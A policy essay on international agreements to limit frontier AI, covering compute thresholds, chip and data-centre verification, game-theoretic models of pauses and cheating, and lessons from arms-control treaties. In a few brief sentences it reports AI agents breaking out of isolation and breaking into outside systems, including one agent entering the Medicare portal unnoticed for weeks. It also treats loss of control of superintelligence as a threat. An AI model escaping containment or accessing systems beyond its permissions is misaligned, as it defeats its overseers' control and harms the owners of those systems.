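Nobody yet knows exactly what an agreement should limit. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, but by today's standards the model could do very little. A treaty that banned anything more capable would have prevented most of the useful AI people now have, for no gain in safety. Barnett agrees that researchers can't predict a system's abilities before training it, or reliably translate test results into a level of risk. He concludes that governments should act before the point of no return because they won't be able to tell when it is near. But the same lack of knowledge means they would likely set the wrong limit.

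Limits on training compute also go out of date. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that takes 10,000 H100 chips to train. If efficiency improves threefold a year, about 1,000 would be enough two years later. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, from March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations to train. It estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴, little more than a quarter as many, yet Kimi K2.5 scores 22 points higher on Epoch AI's index. A limit of 10²⁵, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, would cover GPT-4 but not the more capable Kimi K2.5.

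Companies can work around a fixed limit too. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that the officials who wrote the first chip controls underestimated how far developers could get by combining many weaker chips. The controls also relied on the speed at which chips exchange data, which manufacturers could understate or leave adjustable after the sale. An agreement would therefore need to include a body with the power to revise its limits, but this is only a weak reason to delay the agreement.

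Early rules may favour companies already ahead. Roytburg points out that the testing and verification OpenAI and Anthropic want are easiest for a few well-funded companies to provide, and both companies sell closed models. Poorer countries have a similar worry, and Pakistan warned the Security Council that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Governments could exempt small developers, but the exemption would have to shrink as dangerous systems became cheaper to build.

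Some supporters of racing point out that people also learn about safety from experience. OpenAI changed how it isolates models only after its agents had broken out, and aviation became safe as investigators studied one crash after another. Learning from failures works when the survivors can correct the mistake, so it is a good reason to let people use and study systems whose failures would be limited, but not to risk everybody's lives.

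Governments could also prepare now to impose strict limits later if needed, rather than impose them now or do nothing. As an invented example, suppose there is a 20% chance that strict limits will prove necessary, and that imposing them costs 10, whether now or later. If governments wait to find out and the limits do prove necessary, there is a 30% chance that it will be too late to impose them. Spending 1 on preparations would reduce this chance to 5%. The dispute over waiting depends on the real values of these probabilities and costs.

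| Policy | Expected cost if being too late costs 100 | Expected cost if being too late costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Impose strict limits now | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 7.4 | 61.4 |
| Prepare, then decide | 3.9 | 12.9 |

Waiting is better than immediate limits if the harm is moderate, but far worse if the harm is extreme. Preparing is the best policy in one case and close to the best in the other. Most of the measures Barnett recommends are preparations. Governments would locate existing chips, require new ones to report their location, make developers disclose dangerous capabilities and accidents, and exchange information with rival governments about large data centres. These measures wouldn't stop anyone from building AI, but they would all be useful if governments later decided to impose limits.

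### Is December 2026 still early?

An agreement on frontier AI would still come early, while a few American companies lead and a handful of Chinese companies follow. Open-weight models have already matched many of the capabilities of early 2026, so it is late to try to limit those capabilities to a few actors.

Chip supply is still concentrated enough to monitor, but it is less concentrated than it was. By the end of March, Huawei had sold about 1.5 million units of its two main AI chips, according to the estimates Cottier and Bye use. An agreement that covered only Nvidia and its suppliers would already leave many AI chips uncovered.

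It is now clearer who is likely to win. Every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, which also has a large lead in computing power, so American leaders may see little reason to accept equal terms. But nobody knows whether a seven-month lead would be decisive, and leaders who doubt that it would be might still prefer a deal.

Many people and companies already have a stake in existing AI systems. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion by August, and hundreds of millions of people use AI every week. A ban on existing systems would therefore face enormous opposition. A limit on systems that nobody has built yet would threaten fewer jobs and habits, though it would still disappoint investors who are counting on those systems.

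Governments also know more than they did in 2023. They have seen AI agents break into outside systems and have results from trials of how much AI helps beginners in biology. This evidence is enough to justify monitoring and accident reporting, but it doesn't show at what level of capability to stop.

The strongest reason not to delay is the time it takes to build institutions. If negotiators began in January 2027 and took only three years, far less than the chemical weapons treaty took, they would finish in 2030. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, anyone would by then have been able to download models as capable as today's best closed models for more than two years. A new treaty would therefore have to address capabilities that don't exist yet. Until it took effect, governments would need arrangements they could set up more quickly, such as exchanging information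 about data centres and accidents.

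## Whether secret development could be caught in time

An agreement to limit AI would protect a country only if the country could discover a rival's secret project and respond before the project gave the rival a decisive lead. The time it has to do both is the response window. Whether the country would discover the project in that time depends on verification, the methods parties use to check that others are keeping the agreement.

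### What inspectors could find

A brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), identifies compute as one of the most promising things to check, because nobody can build frontier AI without it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) split the work into tracking new chips, finding chips already sold, and making sure known chips aren't used for anything forbidden. Like Barnett, they think inspectors could track new chips from the factory, and they add that nobody today could build such a complex factory in secret.

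Chips already sold are the hardest to track. Of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. But knowing who owns the chips isn't enough to locate them. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that hold about 15% of them, though it looked only for large sites and used public sources. Smuggling makes the count harder. Smugglers may have taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024 alone, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025).

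A large data centre is hard to hide because of its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten work out how this clue fades as the site gets smaller:

| Size, in H100 chips or their equivalent | Power use | What shows from outside | Data centres worldwide that use at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, odd on so small a building | 335 to 1,325 |
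| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

In one test, software that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. This is a single study from open sources, and intelligence agencies may do better, but the test also assumes that nobody is trying to hide a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a state did try, other countries couldn't rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, about what a developer now needs to train a frontier model. Some proposed limits are far lower. One agreement drafted by researchers at MIRI would monitor any cluster of more than 16 H100s, a threshold less than a six-hundredth of the size that satellites can reliably find.

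Inspectors could learn much more inside a known data centre. They could measure the chips' power use and network traffic, compare the results with the developer's records, and rerun part of a declared training run to see whether it produces the same model.

### What they could miss

Developing better algorithms leaves almost no trace. About half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100 chips' worth of computing power to develop, according to an analysis cited in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need more chips to find out which of its ideas worked at scale.

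A secret project would also need skilled researchers. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to frontier AI, few enough for governments to track. Tracking them will no longer help to expose secret projects if AI systems take over the research, because a government could then run one with chips and hardly any staff.

A developer might also spread a training run over many small sites. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful run of this kind reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialized AI chips. Training a frontier model on ordinary devices would take an estimated 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which no government could secretly use. A more plausible danger is a hundred containers of AI chips, each too small to notice. This danger grows as researchers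 find ways to train models over slow connections.

Internal use is hard to check because a finished model can run on few chips. An inspector would have to know what people were asking the model to do, and Scher warns that users could disguise forbidden research as something else. Even the developer may not know what its model is doing. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to record that one of its agents had broken into the Medicare portal.

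### The methods and how ready they are

**Declarations** need no new technology. Each country would list its large data centres, chips and training runs, much as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare relevant activities and open their records to inspectors. Scher suggests that several employees from different parts of a company should also regularly sign statements that it is doing no forbidden research. A competent cheat would lie, but inspectors would then have a specific written claim to disprove.

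Methods for counting chips are partly ready. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video inspections of data centres, which are fairly well established. It also describes a new idea in which officials ask a buyer at short notice to return randomly chosen chips, which a buyer who had secretly resold them couldn't do. Using these methods to enforce American export rules would test them before a treaty depended on them. Chips could also report their own location, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that current chips probably aren't secure enough to prevent tampering, and that someone could fake the satellite signals used to locate them.

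**Inspections** could begin now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and they have the strongest precedent, the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections. But inspecting AI hardware takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding kind of audit, in which inspectors take hardware samples apart and look for active deception, isn't yet feasible. A legal right to inspect may not be enough. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, with no right of refusal, but no member has ever done so.

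**Audited clusters**, data centres with permanent monitoring equipment, are the least ready. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop where about 40 people planned how to develop such equipment. Small demonstrations with off-the-shelf parts looked possible, but participants were still deciding on a schedule.

States already gather intelligence on each other, and they don't need consent to do it. Satellite surveillance of data centres could be in place within a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, although analysts probably couldn't tell AI data centres from others in the images. Agencies could also intercept communications and look for unusual hiring or chip rentals. Scher thinks AI research would be harder to detect than past weapons programmes because it leaves so little physical evidence.

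**Whistleblowers** could start reporting as soon as governments gave them a safe way to report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. For AI, Scher suggests adding asylum for the whistleblower's family. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against secret projects, and automated checks to work best inside known companies.

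Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight published proposals and found that most of the effort goes into monitoring known data centres and less into finding the hidden ones that cheats would use. Political obstacles may also prevent some activities from being monitored. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, considers many checks workable but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile AI devices such as weapons.

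### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, combines several of these methods. In its timetable, as summarised in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, explains how two countries that expected each other to cheat could still make the agreement work:

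1. They would take joint control of new chips. Designers and factories would sell only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries would check.
2. They would find existing chips from sales records and from the size and power use of large data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could locate 98.5%.
3. They would move those chips to licensed data centres called "whitesites", where each country could send auditors to inspect the other's. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare.

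Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, put the initial cost of the equipment at less than $10 billion. It would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. If the technology works, this is cheap compared with what companies already spend on AI.

The plan assumes that China hides the remaining 1.5% of its chips and uses them to build the most dangerous military AI it can. The AI Futures Project calculates that such an effort would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, and puts the effort's chance of staying hidden and moving fast enough at less than 10%.

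Hiding 1.5% of the roughly 1.12 million chips that Epoch AI attributes to China would give a secret project about 17,000 chips, enough to train a model like those at today's frontier. If a million chips worldwide really are unaccounted for, the missing share is about 5%. The claim about a decade therefore has to rest on how slowly a hidden project would improve on that first model. *Additional research for Plan A* says that the team had different intuitions about this and still has "substantial uncertainty".

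Another objection, from a reader of the group's blog, is that China might consider a secret project worthwhile even if it was likely to fail, because the agreement would slow American progress in the meantime. A possible reply is that China would be slowing down too, but a country that was losing the race might accept that.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes in detail how governments would monitor compute, but includes no procedures for making decisions. If auditors found 2,000 chips missing, somebody would have to decide whether this was a violation or a bookkeeping error. Any time the two governments spent arguing would leave less time to respond.

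### What inspection gives away

In 2020 the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that rivals rarely agree to limit their weapons because inspections thorough enough to assure one country that the other is complying may also help it attack the other. An inspector who counts the missiles in a bunker, for example, learns where the bunker is. If every inspection thorough enough to reassure one side would endanger the other, the two can't reach an agreement, even one that would benefit both. Coe and Vaynman found evidence of this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

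Inspections could weaken the protection they are supposed to provide by exposing information to rivals. A rival with a full list of data centres would know which buildings to bomb. Access to the data centres' networks could help hackers, and the records of a training run could reveal methods that took years to develop. The country with better AI has more methods to lose, and if they leaked, its rival would catch up faster and the response window would shrink.

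Engineers may be able to reduce this problem. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by MIRI, proposes that the inspected country keep its own records of what its chips have done, while devices on the network cables prevent anyone from changing those records later. The inspecting country would pick a random sample of the records, and the inspected country would enter it into a secure computer. The computer would give only an answer in a format both countries had agreed on in advance, such as whether the work was permitted, so the inspectors would never see the code.

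If both countries trusted the secure computer, this would protect training methods, but it would not hide the location of the data centres. Inspectors could also confirm that chips are switched off. That reveals very little, but the owner would have to stop using them.

### How long one country could pause alone

Gan asks how much time a country would have if it paused while its rival kept going. The rival, called the follower, advances through its own research and through diffusion, for example by copying published methods. Suppose the gap in capability is G, the follower's own research closes a fixed amount a each month, and diffusion closes a share d of whatever gap is left. If the leader stops, the gap shrinks each month by

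a + dG

Diffusion slows as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to copy. If the gap starts at G₀, then after t months it is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/d)e^(−dt) − a/d

The follower catches up when this reaches zero. The catch-up time is

T = ln(1 + u)/d, where u = dG₀/a

The ratio u is diffusion divided by the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. Suppose d is 0.133, u is 3.9 and the gap starts at 100. At first, diffusion closes the gap by 13.3 a month and the follower's own research closes it by 3.4, for a total of 16.7. The follower needs 12 months to catch up, rather than the six it would need at that initial rate, because diffusion slows as the gap shrinks. When the gap is down to 10, diffusion adds only 1.3 a month and the total is 4.7. A leader with a six-month lead can therefore stop for a year before losing it.

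The six- and 12-month figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the model to match them. If both are right, the formula implies that about four-fifths of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion, so better security would give the leader more time. In Gan's full model, where research speeds up as AI improves, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9.

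In the scenario from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a race between the two countries has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the leader pauses alone for 12 months and works on safety, the chance falls to 29%. A longer pause would let the follower overtake it. If both countries pause, they can pause for longer, and the chance falls to 7% after two years and 2.3% after three.

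Those figures apply only if whichever country finishes first can also end the danger from the other's AI. If it can't, a two-year joint pause still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe, because the follower has done less safety research and eventually finishes too.

A rule that would reduce risk if only one country were developing AI can increase the danger to the world when a rival is racing. Gan considers a rule that slows the leader whenever its monthly risk gets too high. This would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65% if there were no rival, but with a rival racing it raises the worldwide chance from 80% to 97%. The leader slows down late in development, so the follower catches up when both have very dangerous systems. Spreading the delay over the whole period works better. If the leader devotes 5% of its compute to making AI more capable and 25% to safety throughout, the worldwide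 chance is 41%.

### When monitoring deters a secret advance

Gan then supposes that both countries agree to pause, but either could secretly continue. Each country's payoffs are as follows.

| | If the rival pauses | If the rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries advance and each gets a payoff of 1.0. The payoffs are based on assumed values. Survival is worth 1 and control of the future another 4, while pausing subtracts 0.2 and developing AI subtracts 0.8. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. If both pause, each has a 90% chance of surviving with half the control, which is worth 3, so each gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5.

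Monitoring gives the honest country a chance to discover the advance in time and restart its own programme. The cheat then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If the chance of timely discovery is p, cheating doesn't pay as long as

2.5 ≥ 3.2(1 − p) + 1.0p

This requires p, the chance that monitoring uncovers a secret advance within the response window, to be at least 32%. More intensive monitoring and a longer window both raise p. If monitoring would uncover a secret advance at an average rate of m times a month, and the window lasts w months, p is 1 − e^(−mw). To reach 32%, m has to be at least 0.383/w.

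Both countries also have to be willing to pay. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each than a race, and Gan assumes that monitoring costs each of them 27m. They will therefore refuse any m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. An agreement is possible only if the monitoring needed to deter costs no more than cooperation gains:

0.383/w ≤ 1.5/27

The response window must therefore be at least 6.9 months. Nobody has measured the payoffs or the cost behind this figure, and Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values for survival and control.

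With just enough monitoring to make cheating not worth the risk, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Even if both countries paid the most they were willing to and had the full 12 months to respond, the cheater would succeed about 51% of the time. Such an agreement might deter a government that weighs its options carefully, but it would give little protection against one that misjudged them.

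Even after both countries sign the agreement and pay for the monitors, mutual racing also remains an equilibrium, because each will cheat if it expects the other to. The agreement makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, so the two governments would still have to convince each other that they intended to comply.

### Why the window shrinks

The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months when the pause begins to 5.7 months two years later because both countries keep adding chips, even though neither country's AI has improved. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that a fourfold increase in research compute doubles the speed of research. After two years, a country has 16 times as much compute, so a secret project would do its own research four times as fast.

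The simple formula gives nearly the same result. When a is four times as large, u falls from 3.9 to about 1, and the catch-up time falls to 5.1 months. A shorter window requires more monitoring, which eventually costs more than the agreement is worth:

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time in months | Value of cooperating, after paying for monitoring | Better than a race, worth 1.0? |
|---|---|---|---|
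| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | No |

With Gan's numbers, cooperation can last until month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last until month 31.8, close to the end of the planned three-year pause, when a secret advance would no longer have time to succeed. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement couldn't begin. Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring, not the secrets it exposes. If exposing those secrets harmed each country as much as the inspections cost it, the total burden would double and, with Gan's other numbers unchanged, Coe and Vaynman's problem alone would rule out an agreement.

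Delays in responding also reduce the time available. If the honest country needed two months to restart its programme, cooperation would last only until month 10.9. A country that had to build a new data centre first would need longer. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, according to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. With a four-month delay, the agreement would fail within six months. A country that had kept its data centres running for customers and safety research could probably switch them back much sooner.

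Closely matched countries have less time to detect secret development. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement would be possible at the cost Gan assumes. This complicates the argument that rivals should make a deal while they are still evenly matched, because they may find fair terms easier to agree on but harder to enforce.

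Making cooperation more valuable is one way to gain time. If the agreement also required the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors could verify that it did, cooperation would last until month 25.5.

These dates depend heavily on how dangerous the countries think a race would be. Gan's payoffs assume a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but the scenario implies 80%. At 80%, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than restart the race. The rival would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. Six months of safety research would make the threat to restart believable, but cooperation would then last only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the risk were much lower, an agreement would be worth less, and cooperation would fail almost immediately.

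The model also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is decisive, for instance because the follower could use its temporary advantage in a cyberattack. If all that mattered was reaching the most advanced AI first, the follower would gain little by cheating. Even if the follower cheated from the first day and nobody responded for three years, the leader would restart on schedule and still finish first, because it has much more compute.

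Plan A's five-year pause is far longer than 18.9 months, but its chip controls would change the calculation. Gan assumes that a secret project can use the country's growing supply of compute. Under Plan A, new chips would go to whitesites, where the other side's auditors would see if a government seized a site to restart development. A hidden project would therefore have only the chips it had at the start.

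Those chips would still become more useful if algorithms improved. After five years at the threefold yearly improvement found in past language models, 17,000 hidden chips could do the work of about 4 million. A pause that also stopped algorithm research would slow this, but that research is the hardest part for inspectors to see.

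## Getting states to join, comply and stay

Monitoring protects a country only if its rivals have agreed to limits and have reasons to keep to them. Such agreements are hard to reach and maintain because the right countries have to join, each has to accept what its rivals gain, no world government can punish a country that cheats, and leaders have to win over people at home.

### Who has to join

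How well an agreement prevents loss of control of a superintelligence depends on the least careful country able to build one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also paused but nobody restrained the rest of the world, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

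Most governments matter little at first, because their countries have no frontier developers and few chips. They would matter later, since a company facing limits at home could move to a country without them, much as shipowners register ships in countries with looser rules. Scher and colleagues propose offering such countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and threatening sanctions if that fails. The offer may appeal to many poorer countries, which care more about getting chips, data and computing power than about writing their own rules, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study for the London policy institute Chatham House.

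The Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge University, argues that institutions facing similar problems are arriving at similar priorities without negotiating, and that this convergence lasts longer than a negotiated framework, which can collapse when governments change. That may be true of data protection, where a country benefits from good rules even if its neighbour has none. Convergence is less help with a weakest-link risk, where one country's restraint achieves nothing if another goes ahead.

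### When a fair limit favours a rival

Two countries may both gain from an agreement and still fail to make it, because one gains more. In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco expressed this as a formula. A country that gains V, while its rival gains W, values the agreement at

U = V − k(W − V)

where k measures how much the country minds falling behind. Suppose an equal limit on training runs is worth 4 to the United States and 6 to China, because the United States has more of a lead to give up. The United States values it at 4 − 2k and refuses if k is above 2. China values it at 6 + 2k, and American officials may find its enthusiasm suspicious. Cutting both countries' computing power by half has the opposite fault, since the leader stays as far ahead in proportion as before.

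A concession on another issue can solve the problem. If China made one that transferred 1 of its gain to the United States, each country would gain 5 and k would no longer matter. A large shared danger also makes agreement easier. If the limit prevented a catastrophe, and that was worth a further 40 to each country, the United States would refuse only if k was above 22. Who gains more will therefore matter most to leaders who doubt the danger.

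The weaker country has a similar fear. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers the case of a government that expects the United States to threaten its country's survival with powerful AI. Such a government has strong reasons to want limits on American AI and to distrust any limits that leave the United States ahead.

### Enforcement without a world government

No court can force the United States or China to comply with an AI agreement. Finke describes a favourable case in which members hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could stop the others' development by withholding its key. Without such hardware, the main penalty for breaking the agreement would be a damaged reputation. That matters to a country that expects to keep trading with the others, but it may not deter one that is about to gain a decisive advantage.

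The threat of later punishment deters a state from cheating only if that state cares about the future and the others will still be able to hurt it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* compares AI with successful arms control on eight dimensions and rates AI as less favourable on most of them. These ratings are one author's judgement, but AI does differ from those cases in that a single act of cheating could leave no later chance to punish it.

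Smaller countries are easier to punish because few could replace the chips and cloud services that the leading powers would deny them, and they would be less able to retaliate. So the agreement would be easiest to enforce against the countries least likely to build superintelligence.

### Companies, legislatures and elections

AI companies profit from speed and secrecy, so they have reason to resist capability limits and inspections. They also have far more money than their regulators. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million for two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than major laboratories spend in a week. The digital industry increased its spending on lobbying in Brussels by more than half in four years, to $175 million in 2025. Governments sometimes lobby for their companies, as France and Germany did when they persuaded the European Union to weaken its rules for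 general-purpose models.

This imbalance also makes promises to other countries less believable. A government that relies on companies to report on their own models can't confidently assure a rival that those companies are complying.

A formal treaty in the United States needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, and a later president may still abandon it. The United States has joined the Paris climate agreement twice and left it twice. Chinese negotiators would have to consider whether an American promise would last beyond the next election. The Chinese government faces no such elections, but Wilkinson and colleagues think it cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

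### Does agreement need a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that better-designed summits won't remove these barriers, and that rapid progress may be possible only after an AI crisis. A crisis shortens the time for decisions and weakens the people who would normally block them. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, states agreed to binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had previously prevented. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter capital rules for banks and a new Financial Stability Board.

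In their view, the financial reforms went far because all the major economies suffered at once, officials understood how the damage spread, and central banks and the G20 already existed. By the same reasoning, an AI accident would be most likely to produce an agreement if it hurt both the United States and China and its cause was clear. An accident that crippled only one of them could look like an attack, or the other could see it as a chance to pull ahead.

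A crisis does not guarantee an agreement, however. The first attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control failed, even though they had already destroyed two cities. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* adds that future technologies may not demonstrate their dangers in advance. Governments can also reach an agreement before a disaster. They agreed to protect the ozone layer when most of the predicted harm to people was still to come, although the discovery of a hole over Antarctica had alarmed them.

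Waiting for a serious loss of control before acting would be a terrible plan if the first one were irreversible, and Wilkinson and colleagues don't recommend it. They want governments to draft treaties and agree on red lines now, set up emergency channels between rivals, and give AI safety institutes formal powers to act in a crisis. Their bleak view of diplomacy dates from March 2026, six months before the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China.

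### What four earlier agreements suggest

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control all dangerous atomic work. His plan built on the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which relied more on transparency and cooperation than on immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch added penalties that no country could veto. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors while the United States kept its bombs until the system was working. Soviet diplomats wanted the bombs destroyed first. Negotiations lasted until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, according to *you need to know about the baruch plan*.

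Neither side would give up its protection in return for a promise. Each would have risked less by taking smaller steps in turn, but the plan might still have failed, because Stalin already had a bomb project and gained from delay. The order of steps should be easier to settle for AI because nobody has built superintelligence, so two countries could stop larger training runs on the same day without either having to disarm first. But inspections would still expose secrets from the start, and a country a few months behind could still use long negotiations to catch up.

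The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 shows that an unequal bargain can last. Five countries kept their nuclear weapons, while the other members agreed not to acquire them in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of disarmament talks. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do, including India, Pakistan and Israel, which never signed the treaty. Of its roughly 190 members, only a few, including Iraq, Libya and North Korea, have broken the rules by seeking a bomb.

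The inequality still causes resentment. In May 2026 the treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* describes a dispute between the United States and Iran over the text. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the nuclear powers' reluctance to discuss disarmament seriously.

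A similar bargain on AI would have to offer more. Most countries lose little income by not having nuclear weapons, but could lose a great deal by going without advanced AI. The nuclear treaty also mainly restrains countries that don't have the weapon, whereas the countries most likely to lose control of a superintelligence are those already leading in AI. The world might not survive even one uncontrolled superintelligence, though it has so far survived North Korea having the bomb.

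Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries are phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Nearly every country has ratified it and none has withdrawn. To discourage countries from staying out, the treaty barred members from importing the chemicals from non-members, and later from exporting to them. Poorer members got more time and, from 1990, money to help them switch.

Trade limits of this kind grow stronger as more countries join. Suppose joining costs a country 3 a year, and the imports it might lose are worth 10 a year. If members supply a fifth of those imports, staying out costs only 2, so the country stays out. Once members supply more than 30%, it is better off joining. If it also supplies these goods, its joining raises the cost of staying out for the next country.

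AI chips are well suited to this approach because few countries can make the best ones. But the threat of trade limits is weakest against China, which makes its own chips, and such limits can't stop anyone from downloading an open-weight model. AI companies also have no safe substitute for superintelligence that would earn them the same profits, whereas chemical companies could sell substitutes for the banned products.

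The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has 189 members but no inspectors. It restrained countries that meant to comply, but it also helped the Soviet Union hide its intention to cheat. After signing, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted to the programme in 1992.

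Large AI training runs would be harder to hide than germs in a vaccine factory, but research on algorithms would be easier to hide, as the Soviet biological weapons programme was. That programme also shows the risk of relying on whistleblowers. Despite its size, none of its senior scientists defected until Vladimir Pasechnik did in 1989.

### Three possible designs

A treaty open to every country would have the most legitimacy, but if it needed every country's consent, the most reluctant government could weaken it. Wilkinson and colleagues see this danger in the United Nations' consensus process. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) argues for smaller meetings that develop trusted solutions, which larger gatherings can adopt later.

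Scher and colleagues propose a pact led by the United States and China. The two would be the first members of an executive council, which could later admit other powerful states. Coalition members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and research that advances AI towards superintelligence. They would require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations, and monitor them. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which anyone can already download, took almost six times the upper limit, so the pact would forbid new training runs of that size.

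Two countries can reach decisions faster than 190, but they worry more about relative gains because each has only one rival to watch. Either could also end the pact by leaving. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposal would give up the American lead and could leak sensitive information, and that surveillance of chips and researchers could help authoritarian governments. They consider a race more dangerous in every respect that matters to them. This includes the concentration of power, because they expect that a race that produced an aligned superintelligence would leave one to ten people in control.

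In the most ambitious design, countries would build advanced AI together. Finke explains that the people running a single project could balance safety against capability without fearing a competitor. If members shared the project's results, they would have less reason to worry about who was ahead. But the leading country would have to give away its methods, and the project could become more powerful than any of its members, which would bring all the dangers of a singleton.

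| Design | Who could block it | What happens to countries that stay out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty open to all | Any country, if it requires consensus | Little, unless members restrict trade | Weak or slow rules |
| Pact led by the US and China | Either of the two | Pressure, loss of chips, perhaps sabotage | Rivalry between the two, and resentment elsewhere |
| Joint project | Any country whose technology it needs | Members would still have to stop rival projects | Concentrated power |

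These designs could be adopted in sequence. A pact between the two leading countries would cover most of the immediate danger, and trade terms like the Montreal Protocol's could then draw in other countries. Scher and colleagues suggest a closely monitored global project as one possible condition for eventually lifting the limits. By then, the members would have some experience of working together.

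### How an agreement should end

Governments will want to know how they could leave before they join. Earlier treaties allowed it on very different terms:

| Treaty | Notice required | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years | Japan |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Three months | North Korea |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Six months | United States |
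| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Three months | Nobody |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | One year, after an initial four years | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | One year, after an initial three years | United States, twice |

Finke found that none of the treaties in the survey specifies what would show that its purpose had been achieved. This mattered little for the ban on biological weapons, which nobody expected to lift. But most supporters of limits on AI want the limits to end eventually, because people would otherwise lose the benefits of better systems.

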